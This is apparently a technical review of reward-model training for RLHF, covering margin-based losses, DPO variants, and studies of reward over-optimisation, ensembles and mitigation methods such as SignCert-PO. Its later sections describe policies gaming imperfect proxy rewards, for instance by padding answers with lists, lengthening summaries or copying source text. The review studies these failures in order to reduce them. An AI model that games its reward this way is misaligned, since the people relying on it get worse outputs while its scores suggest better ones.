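Meta's annotators for Llama 2 picked the better of two outputs and rated it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) turned these ratings into margins for the offset loss. They trained one helpfulness reward model without margins, one with small margins (1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, from the clearest rating to the weakest) and one with large margins (3, 2, 1 and 0). The table gives each model's accuracy on Meta's held-out pairs.

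| Margins | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Small | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| Large | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

With the large margins, accuracy rose most on the clearest pairs, by 1.6 points, and fell by 0.2 points on near-ties. Both sets of margins give near-ties a margin of 0, so accuracy on them changed only because the same model weights score every pair.

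The overall gain of about half a point is close to what chance could produce. Meta held out 1,000 pairs from each of 14 weekly batches. Even if all 14,000 were helpfulness pairs and two models disagreed on only 10% of them, the standard error of the difference between their accuracies would be about 0.27 points. Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on clear pairs matters most for improving the chat model. But as the chat model improved, annotators rated more pairs as near-ties and fewer as having one significantly better response, so the pairs that benefited most from margins became rarer.

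Touvron and colleagues also plotted a histogram of test-set scores. Margins moved the scores towards two extremes, and larger margins split them more sharply. The offset loss should have roughly this effect. Suppose 90% of annotators prefer one output, the two scores are centred on zero, and a sigmoid maps them to the range from 0 to 1. Without a margin, the gap that minimises the expected loss is 2.20, and the outputs score 0.75 and 0.25 after the sigmoid. With a margin of 3, the gap rises to 5.08 and the scores become 0.93 and 0.07.

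The researchers warned that reinforcement learning algorithms such as PPO can be sensitive to changes in the reward distribution, and they recommended further work on calibration. Meta standardised its scores before PPO, which removes a uniform stretch in the scores but doesn't merge two clusters.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) compared the plain, offset and scaled losses on identical pairs. Three to five annotators judged each pair on a scale from "much better" for one output to "much better" for the other, with no option for a tie. The researchers averaged the three closest judgements and rounded the result. They dropped pairs if those three judgements were still far apart or the average rounded to zero, which left 6,766 training pairs with a strength of 1, 2 or 3. These steps raised agreement between annotators, measured by a weighted kappa, from 0.49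 to 0.88, though partly by discarding the disagreements that kappa measures.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on these pairs, with a separately chosen learning rate for each loss. They then repeated the comparison from a different starting point, a reward model that they had already trained to predict helpfulness ratings. The RewardBench scores, which average the accuracies in four categories, were:

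| Starting point | Plain | Offset | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Model trained on helpfulness ratings | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |

The model trained on ratings scored 93.0 before any training on preference pairs. Further training with the scaled loss improved its score, while the offset loss left it unchanged and the plain loss lowered it slightly.

When training started from the chat model, the plain and offset losses gave the same average score. With the offset loss, the reward model scored 4.1 points higher on safety, but 3.1 points lower on reasoning and 1.8 points lower on difficult chat pairs.

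Wang and colleagues think the scaled loss did best because it makes the most effective use of preference strength. It may also have helped that annotators probably mislabel strong preferences less often, so multiplying the loss by the strength gives more weight to reliable labels. Unlike an offset, scaling doesn't change the best gap for a pair whose labels all have the same strength.

A language model can also supply the ratings. In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) had GPT-4 grade pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data on a four-step scale like Meta's. Offset margins based on these grades raised accuracy from 64.26% to 65.56% on the graded pairs and from 60.77% to 61.68% on the dataset's test set. A 7-billion-parameter Llama reward model trained without margins reached 71.68% on the same test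 set, so other training choices mattered far more than the margin.

### One margin for every pair

A fixed margin needs no extra labels. For *Skywork-Reward*, Liu and colleagues trained Gemma-2-27B with eight losses on the same 82,000 or so pairs. These are four of the results on RewardBench:

| Loss | Average | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
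| Bradley-Terry with a temperature | 93.7 | 94.3 | 91.7 | 92.7 | 96.3 |
| Hinge | 93.3 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 92.6 | 96.3 |
| Squared | 92.3 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 93.3 | 96.7 |

The temperature loss divides every score gap by a constant before applying the sigmoid. A network can undo this by multiplying its scores by the same constant, so the temperature adds no information about the pairs. Accuracy still fell by 1.5 points on chat and rose by 0.7 on safety. The hinge loss differs from the plain loss by similar amounts, so its average deficit of half a point is weak evidence against it. The squared loss did clearly worse on chat, by 5.6 points. It narrows any gap wider than the margin, which may have hurt accuracy on pairs where one output is obviously better.

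The maintainers of RewardBench told Liu and colleagues that about 5,000 prompts in one source of their training data might match the benchmark's test prompts. The researchers removed the matching pairs and retrained with the plain loss. The 27B model's average rose from 93.8 to 94.3, so the overlap had apparently not inflated the earlier score. But the comparison of losses used the original data, and nobody knows whether the overlap favoured one loss over another.

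Most of these labels also came from a model. For 73% of the pairs, the reward model ArmoRM scored five outputs to a prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring became the accepted and rejected outputs. Margins distort the best gap when people disagree, and these labels don't reflect that disagreement, so the losses might rank differently on human labels.

*APLOT* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2025) includes a fixed offset margin of 1 among its baselines, using an earlier paper's results for Gemma 2B trained on 40,000 pairs from the Unified-Feedback collection. On held-out pairs from that collection, the margin raised accuracy from 68.8% to 69.6%. It also raised the RewardBench average from 64.5 to 66.1, with reasoning up 7.9 points and safety down 3.1. NVIDIA's test of the offset loss showed the opposite pattern, with safety improving and reasoning getting worse, so neither pattern looks like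 a general property of margins.

Li and colleagues also trained reward models on 20,000 Skywork pairs with 20% label noise. A fixed margin raised average accuracy over three test sets from 72.4% to 74.0%. Accuracy rose by 4.7 points on a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but fell by 1.1 points on Unified-Feedback. The higher average fits the idea that a fixed margin can protect a model from wrong labels early in training.

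### Margins that the reward model computes for itself

Qin and colleagues noticed that their more accurate reward models gave wider score gaps on average, and took this as a reason to train for wider gaps. But greater accuracy could equally have caused the wider gaps. A model that predicts the labels better can lower the Bradley-Terry loss further by widening its gaps, so the correlation would appear even if wider gaps didn't improve accuracy.

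Their method needs no ratings. It averages the score gaps in each training batch and uses this average as an offset margin, but only for pairs whose gap is below it. Suppose a batch contains gaps of 0, 1, 2 and 5, which average 2. If training treats the average as a constant, the pushes are:

| Score gap | Plain loss | Batch-average margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
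| 5 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The margin therefore concentrates training on pairs with below-average gaps, and it grows as the scores spread out.

Qin and colleagues tested this on five models, from 410 million to 7 billion parameters, and six preference datasets. Accuracy rose in all 30 comparisons, with a median gain of 0.7 points. The largest gain was from 58.92% to 65.23%, for Pythia-410M on Anthropic's data. That baseline was unusually weak, since the plain loss reached between 67% and 72% on the same data with the four larger models. The 7B model gained an average of 0.4 points over the six datasets. Most of these gains are too small to mean much individually. One of the test sets has 952 pairs, so each accuracy measured on it has a standard error of about 1.4 points. It is harder to attribute gains in all 30 comparisons to chance in the test pairs, but all the models used the same learning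 rate, which may have suited the margin loss better.

The main method in *APLOT* gives larger margins to pairs that are hard to tell apart, whereas Meta gave them to pairs that are easy to tell apart. It first computes a cost for every combination of an accepted output and a rejected output in the batch:

cost = ½ × similarity + ½ × (1 − σ(score gap))

The similarity measure compares the network's hidden states for the two outputs. Two outputs with a similarity of 0.9 and equal scores have a cost of 0.70, while two with a similarity of 0.5 and a score gap of 3 have a cost of 0.27. The method then uses optimal transport, which matches one set of items with another at the lowest total cost and can split an item among several partners. The margin for a pair is the total cost of matching its accepted output.

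One problem with this calculation is that it compares scores across prompts. Adding 10 to both scores for one prompt would change the margins of other pairs in the batch, even though it would leave the plain loss unchanged.

The sizes of the margins are also odd. Each accepted output in a batch of 32 has a weight of 1/32 to distribute, and no cost exceeds 1, so the formula can't give a margin above 1/32, or about 0.03. A simpler variant in the same paper sums the costs without weights. If the average cost is 0.5, its margin is 16, so large that nearly every pair gets a push close to 1 regardless of difficulty. Li and colleagues report that both variants learned faster than the baselines and reached higher accuracy. Unless their code scales the margins differently from the formulas, attention to hard pairs can't explain both results.

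*APLOT* reached 73.8% on Unified-Feedback and 74.1 on RewardBench with Gemma 2B, compared with 68.8% and 64.5 for the plain loss. The baseline figures come from another paper, so any difference in training set-up could account for part of the gain. In a better-matched comparison, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the Skywork data, *APLOT* scored 92.1 on RewardBench, slightly below the 92.5 Liu and colleagues obtained with the plain loss. On RM-Bench, a harder benchmark, it scored 71.7, against 70.1 for the plain loss. Continuing to train the finished Skywork model with *APLOT* raised its RewardBench score to 94.4, but there was no matching run with the plain loss, so it is unclear how much the margin helped.

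In *ChARM*, Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025) developed an "act-adaptive margin" for a reward model that judges how well a language model plays a fictional character. The reward model can still generate text, and the margin is its language-modelling loss on the rejected output minus its loss on the accepted output. The margin is therefore large when the reward model is more likely to write the accepted output than the rejected one. The researchers treat the margin as a measure of the model's confidence in the label.

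Length can dominate this margin. Suppose the accepted output has 100 tokens with an average loss of 1.5 nats, and the rejected one has 80 tokens with an average loss of 1.6. The margin between the averages is 0.1, but the paper's formula sums the losses over all tokens, which gives 128 − 150 = −22. This removes the pair from training, even though the accepted output has the lower average loss. Averaging over tokens would avoid this.

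The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 4,600 expert-labelled pairs for the attractiveness of a character and 4,900 for consistency with the character's background. They tested it on characters from the training data and on new ones. The average accuracies were:

| Training method | Consistency | Attractiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 56.5 | 55.1 |
| With the act-adaptive margin | 65.0 | 61.5 |
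| With a language-modelling loss as well | 68.6 | 66.4 |
| With extra pairs that the model labelled or rewrote | 69.4 | 68.2 |

The paper's headline gain of 13 points therefore combines three changes, and the margin alone accounts for 8.5 and 6.4 points. Both gains are well beyond sampling error. But the plain model was barely better than chance on new characters, at 50.8% and 52.0%, so it may have been a poor baseline. The margin may also work especially well for role-play, where the ability to write a character probably helps in judging one.

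### Margins from comparing preferences with one another

People find it hard to put a consistent number on the strength of a preference. Chittepu and colleagues instead ask which of two preferences is stronger. If a labeller judges that A beats B more clearly than C beats D, the model's current score gap between C and D becomes the margin for A and B:

loss = −log σ(gap of the stronger preference − gap of the weaker preference)

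The two preferences can concern different prompts, because the loss compares score gaps and any constant added to a prompt's scores cancels.

A stop-gradient makes training treat the weaker gap as a fixed number, so that training lowers the loss by widening the stronger gap. Without it, training would push equally hard to narrow the weaker gap. For example, if the stronger gap is 1 and the weaker gap is 0.8, the loss is 0.598. Changing the weaker gap to −2 would reduce the loss to 0.049, but the model would then rank C below D. To keep training stable, the researchers also limited the margin to between zero and a chosen maximum, and calculated it with a slowly updated copy of the model.

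Only the stronger preference in each comparison changes the weights, so the choice of comparisons determines which pairs the model learns from. With random sampling, a preference stronger than 90% of the others is the stronger one in about 90% of its comparisons, so it trains the model about nine times as often as a preference stronger than only 10%. Chittepu and colleagues also tried even sampling, in which each preference serves as the stronger one equally often.

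The tests used DPO, so there was no separate reward model. Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs that the policy's implicit score (β times the log of the probability ratio) ranks correctly. The researchers also scored the policies' outputs with UltraRM, a larger reward model, and counted how often a policy's output scored higher than plain DPO's.

The policies started from Llama-3.2-3B. In the first test, the researchers trained on all the UltraFeedback training pairs and used the dataset's ratings to judge which preferences were stronger. In the second, they used 5,000 pairs and asked GPT-4.1-mini to judge this instead. All figures are percentages.

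| Loss | Accuracy, all pairs | Win rate, all pairs | Accuracy, 5,000 pairs | Win rate, 5,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2 | reference | 62.8 | reference |
| Fixed margin of 1 | 71.2 | 54.9 | 61.5 | 53.1 |
| Margin from ratings | 71.9 | 61.3 | 61.3 | 56.9 |
| Scaled by ratings | 72.1 | 53.7 | 64.0 | 50.7 |
| Compared preferences, random sampling | 71.1 | 62.4 | 63.0 | 62.2 |
| Compared preferences, even sampling | 80.0 | 57.8 | not tested | not tested |

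Higher accuracy often didn't come with better outputs. In the first test, even sampling had by far the highest accuracy, but random sampling and rating-based margins had higher win rates. In the second test, the scaled loss had the highest accuracy and the lowest win rate, while the fixed and rating-based margins lowered accuracy by about 1.4 points but had win rates above 50%.

Chittepu and colleagues found that with even sampling, the reward model ranked more weak preferences correctly but fewer strong ones. Accuracy counts mistakes on weak and strong preferences equally. Suppose one model misranks ten pairs out of a hundred, each with outputs that differ in quality by 0.1, and another misranks five, each with outputs that differ by 3. The second model is more accurate, at 95% against 90%, but always choosing its higher-scoring output would lose 15 points of quality in total, compared with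 1 point for the first model.

In DPO, a wider gap in the implicit score means the policy has moved further from the reference policy, so adding a margin acts partly like lowering β. Some of the improvement in win rate may come from this extra optimisation. UltraRM had also trained on UltraFeedback, and its verdicts matched those of GPT-4.1-mini on only 69% of 512 prompts. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a different judge, random sampling again came first in both tests. In the first test, its length-controlled win rate was 14.2%, compared with 11.7% for plain DPO.

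Wang and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct using DPO with the plain, offset and scaled losses. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user questions, the resulting policies scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with 95% intervals of nearly three points either way. So the margin's effect on win rate in the smaller model didn't show up here, although the 70B model had already had much more training before the experiment.

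### Why the results disagree

When researchers tested the plain loss and a margin on the same data, overall accuracy usually changed by less than two points in either direction, and by less than one in the tests on the largest models, apart from the squared loss. Chittepu and colleagues trained with six random seeds, and their confidence intervals for accuracy range from ±0.1 to ±0.4 points. The other comparisons give one figure per setting. If their results vary similarly between runs, a difference of half a point could easily shrink or disappear in a repeat run.

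The data can matter much more than the loss. With the plain loss, Liu and colleagues raised Gemma-2-27B's RewardBench score from 88.1 to 93.8 by replacing 700,000 pairs with their own, much smaller set. By comparison, the plain loss beat the hinge loss by 0.5 points. After more filtering, they reached 96.3 with 66,000 pairs, but they couldn't tell whether the higher score reflected a better reward signal or overfitting to the benchmark.

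Tuning could explain differences of that size too. A margin's effect depends on the scale of the scores, so a value that suits one model may be too large or too small for another. Wang and colleagues searched for a good learning rate for each loss, which makes their comparison fairer than one with a shared learning rate. But they used the raw strengths of 1, 2 and 3 as offsets, and smaller offsets might have done better. The scaled loss is less sensitive to the scale of the strengths, because Adam largely cancels any constant that multiplies them all.

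The benchmarks also measure different things. Wang and colleagues found that their best model, from NVIDIA, scored 5.7 points below the 27B Skywork model on RewardBench's difficult chat pairs. The two models were within 2.2 points of each other on the subsets with human labels, but the NVIDIA model was 10.8 to 19.2 points behind on those with GPT-4 labels. The Skywork training data included pairs that GPT-4 had judged, which may have helped the model predict GPT-4's preferences. A loss that scores higher on pairs labelled by GPT-4 could therefore be better at learning GPT-4's particular preferences.

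The rules for setting margins also contradict each other. Meta's margins are largest for clear preferences, while those in *APLOT* are largest for similar outputs that the model can't yet separate. Fang and colleagues give the largest margins to pairs where the model already finds the accepted output more likely. Papers report higher accuracy for all of these rules, so the gains may come from something the methods share, such as extra training on pairs that the model already ranks correctly but only narrowly, or from more careful tuning of the new method than of its baseline. Training the same model on the same pairs with the margins shuffled at random would help test whether the gains depend on matching margins to individual pairs.

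The scaled loss produced higher accuracy than the plain loss and rating-based offsets in both of NVIDIA's comparisons and in both DPO tests by Chittepu and colleagues. In the DPO tests, however, it had the lowest win rates among the alternatives to plain DPO.

### What pairwise accuracy leaves out

Pairwise accuracy depends only on whether each score gap is positive, so it can't detect a stretch in the scores that would weaken the KL penalty. In the Llama 2 test, large margins changed average accuracy by only 0.4 points but visibly changed the distribution of scores that a policy would receive as rewards.

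Accuracy on held-out pairs is also weak evidence of how well a reward model will judge outputs that only an optimised policy would produce. Touvron and colleagues note that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on outputs from a new version of the chat model, so they collected fresh pairs from the latest version before each round of training. They still expected a more accurate reward model to lead directly to a better chat model, other things being equal. The DPO results above show that this condition often fails, since a change in the loss can improve accuracy on weak preferences while lowering it on strong ones.

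Qin and colleagues found a similar mismatch in best-of-n sampling. They used reward models of several sizes to choose among up to 256 outputs, and GPT-4 and a larger reward model judged the chosen outputs. For the smaller of their two policies, the win rate peaked at n = 64 with the 410-million-parameter reward model and at n = 8 with the 2.8-billion-parameter one. Yet the 2.8-billion-parameter model was more accurate on held-out pairs (68.7% against 65.2% on Anthropic's data). Beyond the peak, win rates levelled off or fell slightly.

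In other cases, higher accuracy went with better policies. Fang and colleagues used their reward models to choose pairs for DPO. On CharacterEval, a role-playing benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.25 before DPO, 3.26 after DPO with the plain reward model, and 3.58 after DPO with the reward model trained with the act-adaptive margin and the language-modelling loss.

Li and colleagues used best-of-n with up to 405 samples to check for over-optimisation. The gold reward kept rising for *APLOT*, while for several baselines it levelled off or fell after about 2 nats of KL divergence (roughly 19 samples). The gold reward model was the 27B Skywork model, and the proxy reward models were trained on 40,000 pairs from the same Skywork data. If those labels favour some irrelevant feature, both models could have learned to reward it, so the gold reward would keep rising even as the policy exploited that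 error.

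## Experiments that check the policy with a second reward model

To observe over-optimisation, researchers need to know the true quality of a policy's outputs at many points during training. Paying people to judge them all would cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people. Their experiment has four steps:

1. The large model, called the gold reward model, scores pairs of outputs, and the higher-scoring output in each pair becomes the accepted one.
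2. A smaller reward model, the proxy, trains on these labels without access to the gold scores.
3. Best-of-n or reinforcement learning optimises a policy against the proxy.
4. The gold model scores the optimised policy's outputs.

The experiment defines true quality as the gold score. Calculating this score takes little compute, so researchers can measure how quality changes as optimisation continues. Most researchers who have used this design kept the plain Bradley-Terry loss and varied something else, but their results indicate what a useful margin would have to achieve.

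### Gold reward rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model. Their proxy reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, and the researchers held back 10% of them for testing. Most policies had 1.2 billion parameters, and some had 6 billion.

The researchers set the starting policy's average gold reward to zero and measured drift by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Two formulas fitted the gold reward well:

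best-of-n: gold reward = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (a − b × log d)

The values of a and b depend on the reward model and the optimisation method. (The paper calls them α and β, but β usually denotes the strength of the KL penalty.) A larger a means a faster initial gain, and a larger b means the gain erodes sooner. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start, where it implies an infinite slope.

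The gold reward peaks where its slope with respect to d is zero. For best-of-n, this happens at d = a/(2b), where the gold reward is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, it happens at d = e^(a/b − 1), where the gold reward is b × d.

Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-n. These are illustrative values, not fitted ones.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
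| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Ten samples achieve 72% of the greatest possible gain, and anything beyond about 1,400 samples does slight harm.

With a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, the gold reward under reinforcement learning peaks at 1.48 when d is 7.4 (55 nats) and falls back to zero at about 400 nats. The peak's position is very sensitive to b. Reducing b to 0.15 moves it to about 400 nats, while the same change moves the best-of-n peak only from 6 to 11 nats. A modest improvement in a reward model's robustness could therefore allow much more reinforcement learning.

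In the experiments, reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach a given gold reward. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much different methods optimise. The methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

Larger proxies had a smaller b under both methods. The researchers attribute b mainly to the proxy's mistakes on outputs unlike its training data, and part of the shortfall in a to selection's usual tendency to favour errors. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 pairs were hardly better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 pairs didn't improve the gold reward, whereas training once on 8,000 different pairs improved it substantially. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less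 from optimisation than the smaller one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When the researchers added one, the policy reached a higher proxy reward at a given KL divergence but the same gold reward. The penalty therefore worked like early stopping, ending the policy's drift sooner. The researchers warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

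If this result holds more widely, a margin that only stretched the scores would act like a weaker KL penalty and move the policy further along the same curve. Without a KL penalty, it might have no effect, since Gao and colleagues expect Adam to cancel any rescaling of the proxy. A margin that improved the proxy's ranking of unfamiliar outputs would instead raise the curve. An experiment can separate these effects by comparing two losses' gold rewards at equal KL divergence or at their peaks, but not by comparing them after the same number of training steps.

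The formula also suggests a benefit from retraining the reward model during optimisation. Suppose developers divide a total distance d into k equal rounds and train a new proxy for each, with the same a and b. Adding up the gains gives

gold reward = d × (a − b × log d + b × log k)

With the illustrative values above, four rounds would raise the gold reward at d = 7.4 from 1.48 to 3.53. Gao and colleagues derived this formula but did not test it. The formula assumes that distances add up across rounds, and it must fail when the rounds are very short.

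### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how a and b depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose one for the peak gold reward in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, published in September 2026. Their theory treats the gold rewards of all possible outputs as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Any given prompt makes a fraction p of these outputs suitable as answers. If the dataset contains M comparisons and the policy's KL divergence is at most K, then its average gain in gold reward is at most

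s × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

The K part of the bound follows from a standard inequality. For any positive number t, the policy's average of t × (reward − mean) is at most K plus the logarithm of the starting policy's average of e^(t × (reward − mean)). For normally distributed rewards, that logarithm is at most t²s²/2. Dividing by t gives

gain ≤ K/t + t × s²/2

and the best choice, t = √(2K)/s, turns the right-hand side into s√(2K).

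The data part comes from counting the outputs in the dataset. M comparisons involve at most 2M different outputs, and the labels contain no information about any others. A policy can therefore do no better than pick the best suitable output in the dataset. On average, at most 2pM of these outputs are suitable, and the expected maximum of N normal draws grows no faster than s√(2 log N).

Suppose p is 0.01. With 300,000 comparisons, the gain can't exceed 4.2 standard deviations, and the two parts of the bound are equal at 8.7 nats. With 3 million comparisons, the limit rises to only 4.7 standard deviations, at 11.0 nats. Each tenfold increase in data therefore justifies about 2.3 more nats of optimisation. In best-of-n, where KL divergence is roughly log n − 1, n can therefore grow in proportion to the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues recommend setting the KL budget this way because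 a smaller budget leaves information in the data unused and a larger one risks over-optimisation. The bound shows only that the gain must level off, and doesn't establish that quality must fall.

The bound applies however developers fit the proxy, and would hold even if the dataset listed the exact gold reward of every output in it. Within this theory, no choice of margin can beat the bound, though one loss may come closer to it than another. But the theory also excludes the main way a margin might help. It assumes that rewards are independent, so a model can't use what it learns about one output to predict the reward of an output outside the dataset. Real reward models generalise through features that outputs share, and a margin is supposed to make them rely on better features.

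To test the rule, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 outputs for each of 1,000 prompts and grouped them into 300 pairs per prompt, for up to 300,000 comparisons. They also drew 8,192 outputs for each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n achieved for any n.

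This peak grew linearly with √(log M), with an R² between 0.97 and 0.99 for all three proxies. For the smallest proxy, the R² was 0.992. Log M fitted almost equally well, at 0.990, while √M and M fitted worse, at 0.803 and 0.571. When the researchers sampled the labels from the Bradley-Terry model, so that about a third of them contradicted the gold ranking, the R² values fell slightly, to about 0.95 to 0.96.

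Each fit uses only ten dataset sizes. The researchers enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, from two in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest, so the experiment can't separate the value of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts. The researchers trained no policies. They used best-of-n and also reweighted the sampled outputs to approximate the policy that a KL-penalised objective would reach, and both methods showed the same pattern.

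### Ensembles and the errors they share

Using several reward models might reveal when a policy is exploiting the errors of one. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 1.3 billion parameters. They trained five proxies on the same pairs, varying the order of the data and the random starting values of the output head. They combined the five scores in three ways: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance.

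Suppose the five proxies score one output 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all score another output 2.5. The mean ranks the first output higher, by 3.0 to 2.5, because the single score of 7 pulls the average up. The minimum ranks the second higher, by 2.5 to 2. With λ = 0.5, the variance penalty lowers the first output's score to 1.0 and leaves the second at 2.5.

In best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, all three rules raised the final gold reward by about 30% over the average single proxy. When the researchers flipped a random 25% of the training labels, the improvement was about 75%. The mean led to over-optimisation with the noisy labels, but the minimum and the variance penalty did not in either case. Under PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced over-optimisation, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it. A single proxy needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the gold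 reward.

Subtracting λ times the variance from the mean makes the result depend on the scale of the scores. If a margin doubles every score, the mean doubles but the variance quadruples, so the same λ becomes twice as strict relative to the scores. Taking the minimum has a different problem, because each proxy's scores for a prompt include an arbitrary constant. The lowest score may come from the proxy with the lowest constant, not the one that rates the response worst relative to other responses. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) therefore added a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

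Eisenstein and colleagues also asked how much the members of an ensemble differ. They pretrained five T5 models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each one five times on human preference data. The 25 reward models of each size had very similar accuracies on held-out pairs, with standard deviations of about one point or less. Yet two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed about which of 16 outputs was best more than half the time. Models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more often, including on outputs that models with other pretraining seeds scored lower.

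An ensemble with varied pretraining should therefore catch more errors, and it did. A larger T5 reward model, trained on the same preference data, scored the outputs. On summarisation with the largest proxies, best-of-n beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members didn't. Under PPO, the T5 model's scores for the policy sometimes fell while the proxy reward rose, most often with single proxies and least often with ensembles that had varied pretraining.

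Even in the more varied ensembles, the members shared some errors, and no way of combining scores can correct an error that every member makes. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chat policy for helpfulness, the share of its answers containing lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both the accepted and the rejected outputs in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. The researchers suggest that far from the training data, all the models extrapolate in the same wrong direction, so their agreement gives false confidence.

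Sharing most of the network may reduce an ensemble's benefit less than this suggests. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compares an ensemble of three reward models with a single model that has three linear output heads. The proxy had 1.3 billion parameters and the gold model 6.7 billion. Both versions avoided the decline in gold reward seen under ordinary PPO and reached similar gold rewards. Averaging linear heads gives another linear head, so heads on a shared backbone can make the reward estimate more conservative only if the combining rule uses their disagreement, as the minimum and the variance penalty do.

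### Changing how the policy learns from the scores

Ensembles require several reward models or at least several heads. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) leave the reward model unchanged and adjust how much each score affects the policy. Their method, SignCert-PO, builds on a variant of GRPO. An output's advantage is its score minus its group's average, and if the advantage has the wrong sign, it pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

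The method asks how much the reward model's linear head would have to change to reverse that sign. If h is an output's hidden state and h̄ is the group's average hidden state, the smallest such change has length

Δ = |advantage| / length of (h − h̄)

SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ. Suppose two outputs both have an advantage of 0.5, but the first one's hidden state is 5 units from the average and the second's is 1 unit away, so Δ is 0.1 for the first and 0.5 for the second. With ε = 0.2, the first output's advantage becomes −0.5 and the second's becomes 0.3. The method thus reverses the update for outputs whose scores are fragile, meaning that Δ is less than ε.

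This resembles the geometry of the support vector machine, which divides a gap by the length of the weight vector. SignCert-PO instead divides by a distance between hidden states while the policy trains. It sets ε to a quantile of Δ in each batch, so doubling all the scores doubles both ε and Δ and leaves the multipliers unchanged.

Ono and colleagues tested the method on summarisation and instruction following. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model provided the gold reward for the Pythia 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B policies, and GPT-4.1 Nano provided it for the larger policies. The table gives the percentage of outputs that the gold model preferred to a reference answer.

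| Policy and task | Before training | Plain method | Ensemble | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, summaries | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 66.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 72.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, summaries | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 91.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, instructions | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, instructions | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 50.8 |

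On instructions, the plain method left both policies worse than before training. SignCert-PO improved both, though the larger one by only three points. Its advantage was greatest with Pythia 1B. As that policy drifted, the proxy's accuracy on the policy's own outputs fell towards 50% under the plain method but stayed at around 60% under SignCert-PO. The benefit shrank as the proxy was trained on more pairs. With a very weak KL penalty of 0.001, the gold reward collapsed under both methods, so the penalty was still necessary with SignCert-PO.

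The ensemble did worse than the plain method on all four summarisation tests, in contrast to the results of Coste and colleagues. One reason may be that Ono and colleagues built it from three smaller reward models, to keep the total size comparable. They also chose every method's settings by its gold win rate. This makes the comparison fair, but developers without a gold model can't tune this way, so all the methods may do worse in practice.

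Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to steer the policy towards outputs that the proxy scores accurately. They subtract a multiple of the squared length of the policy's gradient from the objective. This favours flat optima, where small changes to the policy's weights hardly change the proxy reward. They argue that a sharp optimum often involves similar outputs with very different scores, and that at least some of those differences must be wrong if true quality changes smoothly.

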